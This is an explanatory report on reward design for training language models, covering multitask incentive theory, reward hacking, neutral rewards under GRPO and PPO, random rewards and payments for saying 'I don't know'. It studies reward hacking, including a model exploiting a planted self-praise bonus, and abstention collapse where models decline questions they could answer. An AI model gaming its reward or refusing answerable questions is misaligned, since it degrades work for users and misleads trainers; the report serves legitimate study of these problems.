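The designer of a self-driving car can reward arriving quickly without crashing much more easily than making room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the designer may need to reward speed less than is technically possible, and that it is sometimes better to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. They offer no experiment or formal model for this. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework.

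A formal version appeared in March 2026. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an AI system will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation misses. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of effort. They also assume that it behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

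- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it misses

Here wᵢ is the true importance of quality i, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour.

Suppose an essay has two equally important qualities, accurate quotation and depth of argument, but the evaluation covers only quotation. If λ is 0.5 and w₁, w₂ and r₁ are all 1, the system gives quotation a weight of 1 and depth a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, a system with 100 units of effort puts 80 into quotation and 20 into depth. Total quality is then 13.4, compared with 14.1 for the ideal split of 50 and 50.

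If r₁ is zero, accurate quotation earns nothing, both weights become 0.5, and the split returns to 50 and 50. This case reproduces the fixed-wage result inside Wang and Huang's model, although their theorem excludes it by requiring every reward weight to be positive.

The model also makes strong assumptions. Without a reward, the system already divides its effort exactly as the designer wants, and its total effort is fixed, so training can only shift effort between tasks. The designer would therefore have no reason to train it. Real training can also make a system better at a task, so the theorem shows that a partial reward falls short of the ideal, not that it is worse than no reward.

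Wang and Huang say that designers can calculate in advance which qualities will suffer by comparing each quality's weight in behaviour (rᵢ) with its true importance (wᵢ). For many reward models, a computer can work out rᵢ and experts can supply wᵢ. But on a disputed question like the sale of kidneys, the experts may disagree about wᵢ.

Their treatment of a single overall score is also weak. Such a score can respond to every quality, but they count it as covering one dimension because it is one number. By their own formula, it would cause no distortion if it gave each quality its true weight.

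They also argue that the problem grows when models use tools, because evaluators have to check combinations of tools as well as each tool. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. This also assumes that enough of these pairs create qualities of their own and that spending on evaluation doesn't keep pace with them.

Wang and Huang report no experiments of their own, but the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues fit the prediction. Answers improved on what the rubric rewarded and got worse on what it barely covered. Wang and Huang concede that qualities often improve together, which would reduce the distortion.

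### Is a model in training like a worker?

A language model has no wage to spend, can't resign, doesn't get tired, and has no income to protect from bad luck. More fundamentally, workers respond to pay because they want money, but a model doesn't necessarily want reward.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes this last point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. A desire to have the button pressed probably played no part, so the reward probably doesn't strengthen one. Turner concludes that trained systems will probably not make reward their main goal, although they may come to value it somewhat. He limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, including the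 update formula given earlier, and says he is uncertain. He had also not analysed the case that matters most here, reinforcement learning that starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text.

The multitask argument applies whatever the model wants, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not anything in the model represents the score. An outside observer may see the same drift towards measured qualities that a bonus causes in a school. But a teacher can respond to a bonus scheme on the day the school announces it, whereas a model responds only to rewards for outputs it has already produced, so it may take hundreds of training steps to find a loophole, as happened with the planted bonus for self-praise. A teacher can also go back to the old lessons when the scheme ends, while a model keeps its changed parameters until further training alters them.

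Risk aversion matters for only part of the theory. Random errors in a reward make training updates more erratic, but they don't change the average direction if they average out to zero. The last column of the teacher table therefore applies, and it still includes a rate of zero. The formal argument for separate jobs depends on risk aversion, because the benefit it calculates is a reduction in the risk workers bear. The informal argument still applies, because strong pay for one task can't draw attention from another if different workers do them.

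### What a model has to ration

The theory requires a scarce resource, so that more of the measured quality means less of the unmeasured one. For a model, output length is the closest match to a worker's hours. In a 1,000-word essay, every sentence that quotes the law leaves less room for the argument. Without a length limit, the essay can include more of both, but it may then be less concise, as the medical answers were.

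Even with a word limit, the tasks may not compete. If the essays the model already writes with the most accurate quotations also tend to have the best arguments, rewarding accurate quotation will at first improve the arguments too, but if those essays tend to have thin arguments, the same reward will make the arguments worse. This relationship plays the role of C₁₂, and a trainer could estimate it by asking readers to judge a small sample of essays. The estimate would need repeating, because training changes which essays the model writes.

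*Training steps* are scarce too, but the trainer, not the model, allocates them by choosing how many prompts are maths problems and how many ask for essays. The trainer can also see the split at any time. The multitask problem arises because an employer can't observe how a worker divides attention, so it doesn't apply to this choice.

*Shared parameters* are harder to classify. One network produces both the maths answers and the essays, so an update that improves the maths can change the essays. It may make them worse. When Rentschler and Roberts rewarded answers for keeping to a given text, scores on another reading test fell by half. It may also improve them, if the two kinds of work rely on the same skill. Economic theory can't predict which will happen, but if maths training does help the essays, the formula implies a stronger reward for maths. Separate prompts therefore only partly separate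 the jobs. Using a separate model for each would separate them fully, but training on one could no longer improve the other.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* suggests a possible substitute for the cost of effort. It treats the language model as the agent and limits its response with entropy regularisation, which discourages a policy from concentrating all its probability on a few outputs. This penalises extreme changes in behaviour, but doesn't by itself create a trade-off between two qualities.

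### What this means for the laboratory

The case for fixed pay is strongest when a single output, such as one of the laboratory's kidney essays, has both measured and unmeasured qualities. A reward for each correct quotation would encourage the model to keep adding quotations, and the essay's argument would probably suffer even if every quotation were accurate.

A pass-or-fail check is safer. Holmström and Milgrom observe that employers often use rules where they can't use incentives, for example by banning private phone calls at work. Requiring every quotation to be correct works similarly, because an essay that passes earns nothing extra for more quotations. Once all the sampled essays pass, their advantages are zero and the check stops affecting training. The laboratory should still make sure that a model can't pass more easily by quoting nothing. It can likewise give research proposals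 a fixed number of points for a testable hypothesis and none for elaborating it.

The argument gives much less reason to reduce the reward for maths, because the maths problems are separate prompts and a long proof doesn't shorten an essay. The laboratory can give the full reward for correct answers while readers check a sample of essays for any decline in quality.

The theory also does not show that a neutral reward will make the essays good. A teacher on a fixed salary may keep trying to teach well and may improve with practice, but a neutral reward leaves a model's essay-writing ability roughly where earlier training left it, apart from the effects of training on other work. A neutral reward can still be a trainer's best choice when the only alternative is a score that would make the essays worse.

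## How a neutral payment works inside the training algorithm

A neutral payment should make the policy neither more nor less likely to write the same essay again. The obvious candidate is a constant reward, such as 0.5 for every essay. Its effect on the policy cancels out on average, and in some algorithms exactly. But several common features of training code can prevent this, and they are easy to overlook because the reward still looks neutral.

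### Why a constant cancels out

Without a baseline, an output y moves the parameters by its reward times ∇ log π(y | x). If every output to a prompt earns the same reward c, the average update weights each of these steps by how often the policy writes that output:

Σ π(y | x) × c × ∇ log π(y | x) = c Σ ∇π(y | x) = c ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for all parameter values.

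Suppose the policy can write only two essays, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and has a single parameter. Increasing the parameter makes A more likely and B less likely. With the usual choice of parameter, a reward of 1 changes it by +0.2 when the policy writes A and by −0.8 when it writes B. The frequent small increases cancel the occasional large decreases, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

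*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses the same derivation to show that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The baseline can depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on what the policy writes next.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm of this kind. Without a baseline, it applies the steps above one sample at a time, so a constant reward leaves the average step unchanged but adds noise unless it is zero. In the two-essay example, the steps have a standard deviation of 0.4 with a reward of 1 and 4 with a reward of 10. Several steps can happen to go in the same direction and move the policy a long way. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the variance grows without limit as the baseline moves away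 from the average reward.

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward. If every essay receives a reward of 0.5, the critic eventually predicts 0.5 at every point in every essay. The advantage of each token is then the difference between two equal predictions, which is zero. Until then, the constant reward isn't reliably neutral. PPO usually compares the critic's predictions before and after each token, so a token gets undeserved credit if it leads to text whose reward the critic overestimates.

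GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all the rewards are equal, the numerator and denominator are both zero for every output. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) states the standard convention that the advantage is then zero. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a group contributes nothing to the update. The same holds for leave-one-out methods, whose baseline is the average reward of the other outputs. Han and Hu show that subtracting this baseline instead of the group mean only multiplies the update by a fixed factor.

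Suppose the laboratory samples four kidney essays and pays each one 0.5. The table compares this group with three others.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | 0.217 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.49 | 0.4975 | 0.004 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

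In the third row, one essay misquotes the law and receives no reward, so the policy learns to avoid essays like it. In the fourth row, the laboratory has deducted 0.01 from one essay for running slightly over its word limit. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this deduction count as much as the misquotation. A trainer who gives a constant reward through GRPO should therefore avoid adding small bonuses or deductions, or use a variant such as Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

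Bonuses added after the division cause a similar problem. Hu and colleagues add a novelty bonus so that the model can still learn from a group of maths answers that are all correct. They give it only to correct answers, because otherwise the model would also earn it for unusual wrong answers. Nobody can apply that restriction to the kidney essays, so the same bonus would reward essays just for being unusual.

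### Four ways to implement it

When an output has no score, a trainer can drop the prompt, mask the output, assign it a constant reward, or assign it the group's average reward. In GRPO, all four options give the same advantages if every output in the group is unscored, but they differ if the trainer can score only some of the outputs.

Suppose the laboratory samples four research proposals for one prompt and has run pilot studies of two, which scored 0.9 and 0.7. The table lists the advantages of the two scored proposals, then those of the two unscored ones.

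| Implementation | Reward minus mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the unscored proposals 0.5 | +0.25, +0.05, −0.15, −0.15 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| Pay them the scored average, 0.8 | +0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | +1.41, −1.41, 0, 0 |
| Mask them | +0.1, −0.1, no update | +1, −1, no update |
| Drop the prompt | No update | No update |

A constant of 0.5 isn't neutral in this group because it penalises both unscored proposals and rewards the worse of the two scored ones. The policy therefore learns to write whatever the laboratory can score. A constant of 1 would have the opposite effect. The level of the payment matters a great deal when the model's choices affect whether its work gets a score. The next section covers how to set it.

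*Dropping the prompt* takes the least computation of the options because the model doesn't have to write anything. Trainers already do this in maths when a problem is so easy or so hard that every answer would earn the same reward. For example, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each problem before training and kept only problems with 1 to 15 correct answers. But the laboratory would have no new essays for people to read, and it would waste the two pilot results. A trainer should also choose which prompts to drop before seeing the outputs, because resampling until something can be scored selects for scorable work.

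*Masking* keeps the output but removes it from the update. It should also remove the output from the group's mean and standard deviation. If the code fills the gaps with zeros when it calculates the mean, the two scored proposals get advantages of +0.5 and +0.3. Training then makes both more likely, and the unscored proposals tend to lose probability even though their advantage is zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the group contains only one scored output, its score equals the mean, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

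The trainer must also decide whether to average the update over all four proposals or only the two scored ones. Averaging over all four gives this prompt half as much influence.

A mask can cover only part of an output. Hu and colleagues sometimes have the model continue from the beginning of an earlier answer, and they exclude that beginning from the update. Similarly, if a proposal contains a checkable calculation, the laboratory could reward only the calculation's tokens and mask the rest.

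*Paying the average* needs no change to the training algorithm, which helps if the trainer can't modify it. But the zeros it adds reduce the standard deviation, so the scored proposals get ±1.41 instead of ±1. If no output in the group has a score, there is no average to use, and the trainer also needs a constant for that case.

The neutral payment also violates an assumption behind the usual argument for a group baseline, that each output's reward depends only on that output. Here, a good proposal also raises the rewards of the unscored proposals in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO then penalises an output for raising the rewards of the others. The effect is mild in this example. With a leave-one-out baseline, the better proposal has an advantage of 0.13, compared with 0.20 if the baseline included only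 the other scored proposal, so the step is smaller but in the same direction.

The effect is much worse if the trainer tries to reward variety. With two outputs per prompt, a bonus for being different from the other output cancels completely. Gao and colleagues rewarded a model for answering opinion questions in the same proportions as people do. Under GRPO with two answers per question, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected update reduced the error to 0.08. A trainer who wants varied essays on a disputed question can't rely on such a bonus without checking how the algorithm handles it.

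Masking is the safest choice for mixed groups, and a constant is good enough when the whole group is unscored.

### When the payment stops being neutral

Some trainers calculate the mean and standard deviation over a *batch* of different prompts. Suppose a batch contains four maths answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and four essays that each earn 0.5. The essays get advantages of zero, but they reduce the batch's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35. The maths advantages therefore grow from ±1 to ±1.41, which makes the maths updates 41% larger.

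If the essays earn 0.8 instead, the batch mean is 0.65 and every essay has an advantage of about +0.4. The essays' updates still cancel on average, but they are noisy again, as in REINFORCE. They no longer cancel even on average if the code also divides each output's update by its length, as the version of GRPO used by Rahman and colleagues does. Each token in a 500-token essay then gets twice the weight of a token in a 1,000-token essay, so training favours short essays. If the essays' advantage were negative, training would favour long ones. A trainer can avoid both the noise and the length bias by calculating the mean and standard deviation separately for each prompt.

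If a constant reward is given at each step, the total also depends on the episode's length. Suppose a model searches the literature before writing a proposal and gets a reward of 0.1 for each search. Five searches add up to 0.5 and twenty to 2.0, so the model learns to search more, whether or not the searches help. A constant reward should therefore be given once for the whole episode. Even that can favour short episodes if the algorithm discounts later rewards, as is common in classical reinforcement learning. With a discount of 1% per step, a final reward of 0.5 is worth about 0.48 after five steps and 0.41 after twenty.

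Trainers often reuse the same outputs for several updates, although the policy changes after the first one. To correct for this, they multiply each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They also limit the effect of this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which is called *clipping*. Han and Hu prove that a constant added to every reward no longer cancels once the ratio is clipped. If the advantage is exactly zero, clipping has no effect, which is a good reason to make the advantages zero instead of relying on positive and negative steps to cancel.

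The model can still change when all the advantages are zero, because GRPO's objective usually includes a separate *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty applies to every output in the update, so a group of essays with equal rewards still pulls the model's essay-writing back towards the reference. The laboratory may want this if maths training has been making the essays worse. Otherwise, it should mask the essays from the penalty too. Some trainers instead subtract the penalty from each output's reward. In GRPO this makes the rewards unequal, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the differences, as it did with the deduction of 0.01.

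### Paying at random

A trainer could also toss a coin for each output and give a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Like a constant reward, this doesn't depend on quality, and by the derivation above its average effect should be zero. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

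The result doesn't hold for every model or test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object that the reported gains are measured against too low a baseline. They argue that training should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

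Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which stops training from pushing up a token's probability once it reaches a set multiple of its old value. Random rewards raise the probability of both likely and unlikely tokens, but this limit holds back the unlikely ones more. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training therefore strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, which happens to help it with maths.

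*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved the model steadily, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have since found gains on new problems and with other models. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that clipping makes a model more confident but find that confidence alone doesn't improve its answers. They argue that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

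Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general training, and the other from slightly later, after training had begun on selected material that included maths. The later version had produced the saved answers. On new arithmetic problems, it gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both versions were trained with the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so something else about the later version must have mattered. Mao and colleagues suggest that it already had abilities it wasn't using.

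Their most striking result needs more caution because nearly all of the average gain came from one run. When they trained the later version on the earlier version's answers, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The average gain over all 16 was 4.5 points. Random rewards can occasionally produce a much better model by luck, but a trainer needs true answers to tell which run was lucky. The derivation also doesn't cover this experiment, because it assumes that the policy being trained writes the answers, and here the earlier version wrote them.

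The most useful evidence on neutral payment comes from Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, who compared training algorithms using random rewards. Performance stayed flat under a leave-one-out method and REBEL, but PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, in either direction. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO favoured whatever the policy had been likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE didn't. This fits the derivation and suggests that PPO and GRPO add a bias of their own.

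The cause of the gains is still disputed, but a trainer can avoid the problem by not assigning rewards at random. Four coin tosses usually give a GRPO group unequal rewards, and therefore non-zero advantages that clipping can distort, whereas four equal rewards make every advantage zero. Random *auditing*, covered later, is different because it randomly selects which outputs to measure, then bases their rewards on the results.

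### A constant can't be hacked

A constant reward also has a theoretical guarantee against reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If one policy scores higher than another on the stand-in but lower on true quality, training on the stand-in can make the work worse. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that over all stochastic policies (those that choose outputs with some probability), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant or, trivially, both rank every policy identically.

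Under the theorem, a stand-in for true quality is safe for every policy only if it gets the relative gaps between outputs right, as well as their order. Suppose a policy can write three essays: a brilliant one with a true quality of 1, a solid one with 0.6 and a useless one with 0. A stand-in scores them 1, 0.2 and 0, which is the correct order. A policy that always writes the solid essay has an average quality of 0.6 but an average score of 0.2. One that writes the brilliant essay 40% of the time and the useless one 60% of the time averages 0.4 on both. The stand-in therefore scores the second policy higher, although its essays are worse on average.

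Restricting the set of policies can help prevent reward hacking. If a cleaning robot only decides whether to clean each of three equally important rooms, a reward for cleaning two particular rooms can't be hacked, but a reward for cleaning only one of them can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general result with a correction. With a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable stand-in reward exists unless the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie on a single line. This exception is of little help for language models, because their probabilities vary continuously. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help either, because Skalse and colleagues prove the same impossibility for them.

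The theorem supports a constant payment when nobody knows what true quality is, because a constant scores all policies equally and so never ranks a worse one above a better one. For the same reason, the model learns nothing from it. The theorem also shows that a damaging change is possible when training on an imperfect stand-in for quality, but not that training is likely to produce one, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. The medical and maths training described earlier did improve models before it started to harm them.

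The guarantee also covers less when the laboratory trains on maths and essays together, because its reward is constant for the essays but not for the model's work as a whole. Suppose one version of the model scores 0.9 in maths and writes essays worth 0.3, and another scores 0.8 and writes essays worth 0.8. The laboratory's reward ranks the first version higher, while anyone who cares equally about maths and essays prefers the second. The laboratory's reward is therefore hackable relative to that person's values, even though it never favoured bad essays over good ones. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting which policies training can reach or how far it optimises, and validating the result before anyone uses it. The laboratory should follow this advice for its essays too, even though their reward is constant.

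## Setting the neutral payment when the model can choose unscored work

A neutral payment is simplest to set when nobody can score any response to a prompt, as with the kidney essays. It is harder to set for research proposals because the model can choose between proposing a small experiment, which the laboratory will run and score, and a purely theoretical project, which nobody can score. If the payment for the theoretical project is too high relative to what the experiment might earn, the model moves towards work that nobody can check, and if it is too low, the model moves towards experiments that will probably fail.

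### The break-even chance of success

Suppose a scored attempt earns s if it succeeds and f if it fails, an unscored output earns n, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. On average, the attempt earns more than the unscored output when

p × s + (1 − p) × f > n

which rearranges to

p > (n − f) / (s − f)

With payments of s = 1 for success and f = −1 for failure, the break-even chance of success is 0.25 when the neutral payment is −0.5, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.75 when it is 0.5. If attempts at a prompt receive a higher average payment than unscored outputs, training tends to make attempts more common, even if the model has no estimate of its chance of success.

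Raising the penalty for failure works like raising the neutral payment. If the reward is 1 for success, 0 for an unscored output and −λ for failure, the formula gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, the same as a neutral payment of 0.5 with a penalty of 1. In GRPO the two schemes produce identical advantages because their rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

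No single payment is neutral for every prompt. To favour neither experiments nor theory, the payment n has to equal the average reward for attempting an experiment. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. If the model's experiments succeed 80% of the time in one field and 20% in another, the average is 0.6 in the first field and −0.6 in the second. A payment of 0 in both fields therefore favours experiments in the first and theory in the second. The neutral payment also changes as the model gets better at designing experiments.

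### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

The best evidence comes from factual questions, where a model can attempt an answer or say "I don't know". The laboratory's problem differs in two ways. Factual questions have answers, so a trainer can check whether the model was right to decline, but nobody can check in the same way whether a theoretical proposal was the better choice. Declining also produces no work, whereas a theoretical proposal can be good or bad.

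In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on four question sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and "I don't know", which puts the threshold at zero.

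When given retrieved documents, the Llama model answered 47.7% of questions wrongly after the two-level training and 18.8% after the three-level training. Its correct answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%. For the Qwen model, wrong answers fell from 50.1% to 14.6% and correct ones from 47.9% to 37.6%.

They then retrained the Llama model with two other payments for "I don't know". On CRAG, the results moved in the direction that the formula predicts:

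| Payment for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a payment of 0 is best, but their main measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, also counts "I don't know" as 0. If declining is worth half as much to a user as a correct answer, the model trained with a payment of 0.5 scores about two points higher than the one trained with 0.

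In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty instead, using a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it declined far more of the hard puzzles than of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, which sets the threshold at 0.95, it declined everything.

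On harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, Qwen3.5-4B got 11.4% wrong without a penalty and 6.25% wrong with a penalty of 1, which lowered accuracy by about one point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. The share of problems it declined changed by 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. Stating the payment in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for training with it.

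### Does the amount control the choice?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trying four payments for declining to answer multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A wrong answer again earned −1 and a correct one 1. The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order.

| Payment for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
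|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so at a payment of −0.5 it earns as much on average as declining. Neither model declined anything at that payment. At a payment of 0, the Granite model declined most questions, including many it could have answered. Before training, it got 46.8% right when it had to answer, so answering everything earned slightly less than declining everything. The Qwen model got 67.5% right, so answering everything still earned slightly more than declining everything at a payment of 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

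The payment's effect also depends on how often the model declines before training with rewards. On maths problems, the Granite model almost never said "I don't know" at first, and a payment of −0.25 left that unchanged, because training can't reinforce an output that the model doesn't produce. Jha and colleagues then taught it to decline problems it had got wrong and trained it again with rewards. After this, it declined 44.4% of problems when the payment was −0.5 and 96.1% when the payment was 0.

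In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the payment made little difference. They repeated the TruthRL training with payments of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for "I don't know", using three models and three question sets. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions that the model answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, the share rose with the payment when it should have fallen, from 38.2% at −0.5 to 45.5% at 0.5. A trainer therefore has to measure a payment's effect and can't infer it from the formula.

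### Why training can miss the threshold

The formula describes which choice earns more, but training changes the policy in small steps that can lead to a different choice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the model declines three times in a group of four and answers once, wrongly, with a penalty of 4.5. The rewards are −4.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73. With a penalty of 1 its advantage would also be −1.73, and a correct answer would get +1.73. When attempts are this rare, training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should set that threshold at 0.82, so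 training encourages answers with a 60% chance of being right, which the reward was meant to discourage. Dr. GRPO, which Mohamadi and colleagues used for their puzzles, avoids this problem. The problem may partly explain why the payment had so little effect in Zhang and colleagues' work, although Wei and colleagues also used GRPO and saw a clear response.

The other failure is that the model learns to decline every question. This can happen when answering every question loses points on average. The same parameters govern the choice for all questions, so updates from hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. If the model answers with probability a, the reward and the KL penalty each shift that choice in proportion to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so once the model has nearly stopped answering, almost nothing moves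 it back towards answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress in the training log.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 factual questions that the model could answer. Its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward updates from the hard questions in the training set, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. They built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points. The model declined through a special first word, so free-form refusals may behave differently.

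The laboratory could have the same problem. If most of the model's experiments fail, a payment for theory that looks reasonable on average could stop the model from proposing experiments, even in fields where they usually succeed.

### A payment that follows difficulty

The break-even payment depends on the prompt, so a trainer might vary the actual payment by prompt. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate each question's difficulty from the model's own attempts. They set the ideal payment for "I don't know" at 1 − 2p, where p is the share of those attempts that are correct. This payment equals the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up. It is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed.

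This varying payment is the negative of the neutral one. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so a neutral payment for declining would also be 2p − 1. When p is 0.25, an attempt earns −0.5 on average and "I don't know" earns +0.5. The gap is twice what it would be with a payment of 0, which strengthens the incentive, but an attempt still earns more than declining only when p is above 0.5.

It also makes a model trained with GRPO learn less from a rare success on a hard question. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct answer, three wrong ones and four that decline. With a payment of 0 for declining, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.89. Raising the payment to 0.5 raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which lowers that advantage to 1.26. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with a payment of 0. TIAR avoids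 the problem by calculating all advantages with a payment of 0, then adding 1 − 2p only to those of the declined attempts.

Pan and colleagues tested TIAR with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of whether models decline when they should. The main measure, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are warranted. With the Llama model, TIAR beat the fixed payment of 0 on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). The paper claims that TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but on the datasets chosen to represent those categories, it came first or tied for first in two with the Llama model and three with the Qwen model. These mixed results, each from one training run, are weak evidence for a varying payment.

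### Scoring a stated confidence

A trainer can avoid setting a payment for declining by making the model answer every question during training and deciding later which answers to use. Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy, then used a separate program to estimate from each model's internal states how likely each answer was to be right. They withheld the answers with the lowest estimates. At the same answer rate, the error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. Users can also change the cut-off without retraining the model.

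Che and colleagues instead trained the confidence estimate along with the answers, and scored it with the *Brier score*:

score = 1 − (Y − c)²

Here c is the stated probability of being right, and Y is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. A model that states 0.7 gets 0.91 when it is right and 0.51 when it is wrong, an average of 0.79. Stating 1.0 averages 0.70, and stating 0.5 averages 0.75. In general, if the true chance is q, the average score is

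1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

which is highest when c equals q. A rule with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Not every plausible rule has it. If the penalty were the plain distance between Y and c, stating 1.0 would average 0.70 and the honest 0.7 only 0.58, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.
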